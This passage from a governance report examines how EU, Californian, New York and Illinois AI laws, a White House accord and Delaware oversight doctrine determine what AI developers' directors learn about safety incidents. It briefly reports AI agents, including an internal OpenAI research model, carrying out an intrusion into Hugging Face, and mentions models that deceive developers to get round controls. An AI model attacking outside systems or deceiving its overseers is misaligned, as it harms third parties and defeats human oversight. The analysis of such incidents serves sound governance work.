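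Few people can judge whether a new model is deceiving its testers, and the same small organisations keep appearing in these agreements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. They may fear losing their largest customer if developers pay them, and charities may not have enough money to fund evaluations of every model.

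Much of the work of testing completeness does not need these specialists. According to Gomez and colleagues, ordinary skills in auditing computer systems and security transfer well to audits of logging, monitoring and incident response. An experienced bank auditor could trace 100 logged events through a developer's escalation process, with an engineer helping to interpret them. Matching two teams' incident lists might take only a few days and requires no access to a model's code or training data, so directors could ask for it before their next meeting.

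## Legal duties to keep the board informed

Directors can order any of these checks, but few laws require anyone to give them the results. The AI laws passed in Europe and several US states mainly require developers to inform regulators and the public. A company could report an incident to a regulator on time, publish an account of it and still not tell its directors. The duty to keep directors informed comes mostly from ordinary company law, which places it on the directors themselves.

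### Europe's deadlines and the management body

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The only deadline in the text, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 55*, is "without undue delay". The limits of 15 days and two days that Nolan attributes to Article 55 come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may follow to show that they comply.

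Under the code, a company must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the code applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's five days began on about 20 July, and the warnings in May and June did not start any deadline.

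The code also divides responsibility inside the company. It expects the management body in its supervisory role (roughly the board of directors in a US company), or another suitable independent body, to oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk. Executives manage the risks, and an internal auditor or someone in a similar post assures the overseers that the process works. The company must give all of them enough resources, including access to information. A director could cite this requirement when asking for incident records, but the code doesn't specify which documents directors should receive or when. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

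In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This sets a standard for data quality, but only for what the regulator receives. According to Nolan, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the report was timely.

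### What California requires directors to see

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its rules apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

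Under SB 53, an incident report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The law does more for accuracy by banning companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The text does not limit the ban to public statements, but a court might not treat a manager's misleading paper to the board as a statement by the company.

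Only one rule in SB 53 concerns what directors receive. A large developer must provide an anonymous way for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone the employee has accused. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its directors about complaints therefore overlap with a legal duty.

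This rule would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. If the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in late May had reported them, the report could have waited for the next quarterly update, after the break-in. The team's members may not have counted as risk staff, and the rule would have applied only if they believed that the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI had broken the law.

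The rule is also weakly enforced. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to its chapter on reporting and publication, but the rule about directors is in a separate chapter on whistleblowers. That chapter allows lawsuits but sets no fine for keeping a disclosure from the board.

### New York's 72 hours and the Illinois audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form, set by the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California gives them 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

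The two states also differ in when the time limit starts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York, it can start when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. This could matter when responders understand an alert but dismiss it, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June, though the text does not specify whose knowledge counts.

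New York's law has no rule about directors or anonymous staff reports, but it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. The department already supervises banks, so it could learn from their long-standing problems with risk data.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines a 72-hour deadline with California's quarterly rule for directors. From 1 January 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

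The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether that rule would exclude Accenture, which has business ties to Anthropic. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the information the auditor reviewed. That description should help readers judge how much the auditor could check.

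The audit has two gaps that matter to a board. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, but the law does not require it to give the directors the full version. The audit also leaves out the duties to report incidents and to share staff disclosures with directors, because it covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, published reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor could still examine incidents indirectly, because the developer must have a framework that explains how it identifies and responds to them, and must follow it.

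### The White House accord

The commitment that comes closest to describing what information a board receives is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of directors.

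Under the accord, the committee is to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as well as from the auditors, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If those teams reported directly to the directors, they would bypass the executives who otherwise choose what the board hears. But the accord is only one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and it sets no deadline for the reports and no penalty for failing to send them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. A company could therefore comply by giving the committee one favorable presentation a year.

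The accord could still have some legal effect in California. A large developer that falsely claimed to have such controls might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Regulator | Public | Company's own directors | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | First incident report in 2 to 15 days under the code | Summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk | Oversight role under the code; no deadline for papers | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
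| California | Incidents in 15 days or 24 hours; internal-use summaries | Framework; report with each new model | Anonymous staff reports every quarter | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; internal-use summaries | Framework; report with each new model | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 | Incidents in 72 or 24 hours; internal-use summaries | Framework; report with each new model; redacted audit | Anonymous staff reports every quarter | $1 million, then $3 million |
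| White House accord | None | None | Reports to an independent committee; no deadline | None |

Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July with binding rules on independent audits and incident reporting. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026, and no regulator appears to have announced a fine under the European or Californian rules by then.

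### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to stay informed. The rule is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. When Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996, he wrote that a sustained failure of oversight could make directors liable.

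The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors break it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it, for example by disregarding red flags. In both cases, plaintiffs must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell Creameries for failing to oversee food safety. Three people had died in 2015 after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule that managers must pass on such reports. The company answered that it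 had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court ruled that dealing with inspectors did not mean the directors had a way to monitor the company's most important risk.

In the Boeing decision of 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft and allowed stockholders to sue the directors over the 737 MAX. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that staff had no channel for taking safety complaints to the board. Managers' reports to the directors were occasional and dealt mostly with business. Zurn also found it reasonable to infer that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not rule that the directors were liable. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

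These cases show directors what to set up: a committee responsible for safety, regular time on the board's agenda, a rule that managers must report serious warnings, and a route for staff complaints. The reporting rule should bring findings like the 737 MAX test pilot's alarming result to the board.

### Why most claims fail

Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so they must normally first show that most of the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. They can do this by showing a serious risk that those directors are personally liable. They need specific facts to show this before they can use the lawsuit to question witnesses or demand documents. For those facts, they mostly rely on a right to inspect company records. In 2025, Delaware narrowed that right largely to formal records such as minutes and board papers.

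Proving bad faith is harder still, since even a poor system is evidence that directors tried. SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a major cyberattack that was discovered in 2020. Stockholders sued, complaining that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years. In 2022, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit because the company had a reporting system, however weak, and the facts did not suggest bad faith. The law therefore requires far less than complete, accurate and timely data. Directors would probably not be liable even if their board received reports of only a fifth of the important incidents, three months late.

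### Whether the duty fits AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, but the directors also owe the ordinary duty of oversight, as do the directors of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. xAI belongs to SpaceX, a Texas corporation, and Texas lets many companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the shares, for stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf.

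Model safety is almost certainly as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The new state laws also help plaintiffs, because Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. In California, for example, it is now illegal for a large developer to violate its own published safety framework.

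Stockholder suits of this kind have other limits. Any damages go to the company, so a suit is worth little if a model hurts outsiders but costs its developer almost nothing. A private company's stockholders are mostly founders, staff and investors, who have little reason to sue, although a stock market listing would give Anthropic many more potential plaintiffs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, under the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so a suit over the committee's work would probably have to come from an attorney general.

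As of December 2026, no one appears to have sued the directors of a major AI developer for failing to oversee the safety of frontier models. Musk's case against OpenAI concerned its nonprofit mission. Such oversight claims are possible against a large technology company, since a suit accusing Meta's directors of failing to oversee users' privacy reached trial in July 2025. The parties settled on the second day.

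### Whether penalties keep problems hidden

Buie-Moltz reports that Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. The same could happen inside a company, where a manager who knows that an engineer's memo may start a 72-hour deadline has a reason to discourage the engineer from writing it. Lawyers may also want to keep a red flag out of the board's papers, because stockholders could use it to show that directors ignored a warning.

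Laseter's colleague Chris Parker draws a different lesson from product recalls, where companies often find faults that outsiders can't see. He argues that companies need incentives to disclose those faults and credible consequences if they don't. The state laws largely follow this approach, fining large developers for failing to report an incident rather than for having one, and keeping the reports out of public records. Silence is also risky in Delaware after *Marchand*, because minutes that never mention a critical risk are evidence that directors had no system to monitor it.

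The state fines are probably too small to do much harm or good. For the smallest company that California counts as large, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Suppose that reporting an incident would delay a launch and cost $20 million, and that the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected fine for not reporting it would be at most $100,000.

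SB 53 bans retaliation against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not list reports to outside evaluators, so it may not protect staff who disclose information to the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, even though directors may depend on what those evaluators learn.

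### Models that never reach the market

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, but an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. This is a serious objection to Article 55, though it may not excuse OpenAI entirely, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if it does not affect people's rights, so a regulator could argue that a model that attacks outsiders loses the exemption.

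The objection is weaker against the American laws. Maheshwari and colleagues note that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all address risks from internal use. In California, New York and Illinois, the incident rules cover a model based on the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it. Only the published reports on new models depend on release.

The narrow definition of "critical safety incident" leaves a larger gap. Most of the categories in the state laws require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like OpenAI's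 wiki incident. He is probably right about the wiki. The Hugging Face case is more arguable, because ExploitGym tested hacking and was not designed to provoke agents into deceiving OpenAI.

Staff may also start using a model the day after a quarterly summary goes out, so the board might not learn of it from a summary for another three months. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they begin using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use is safe. A board could require that report before internal use begins, without waiting for a change in the law.
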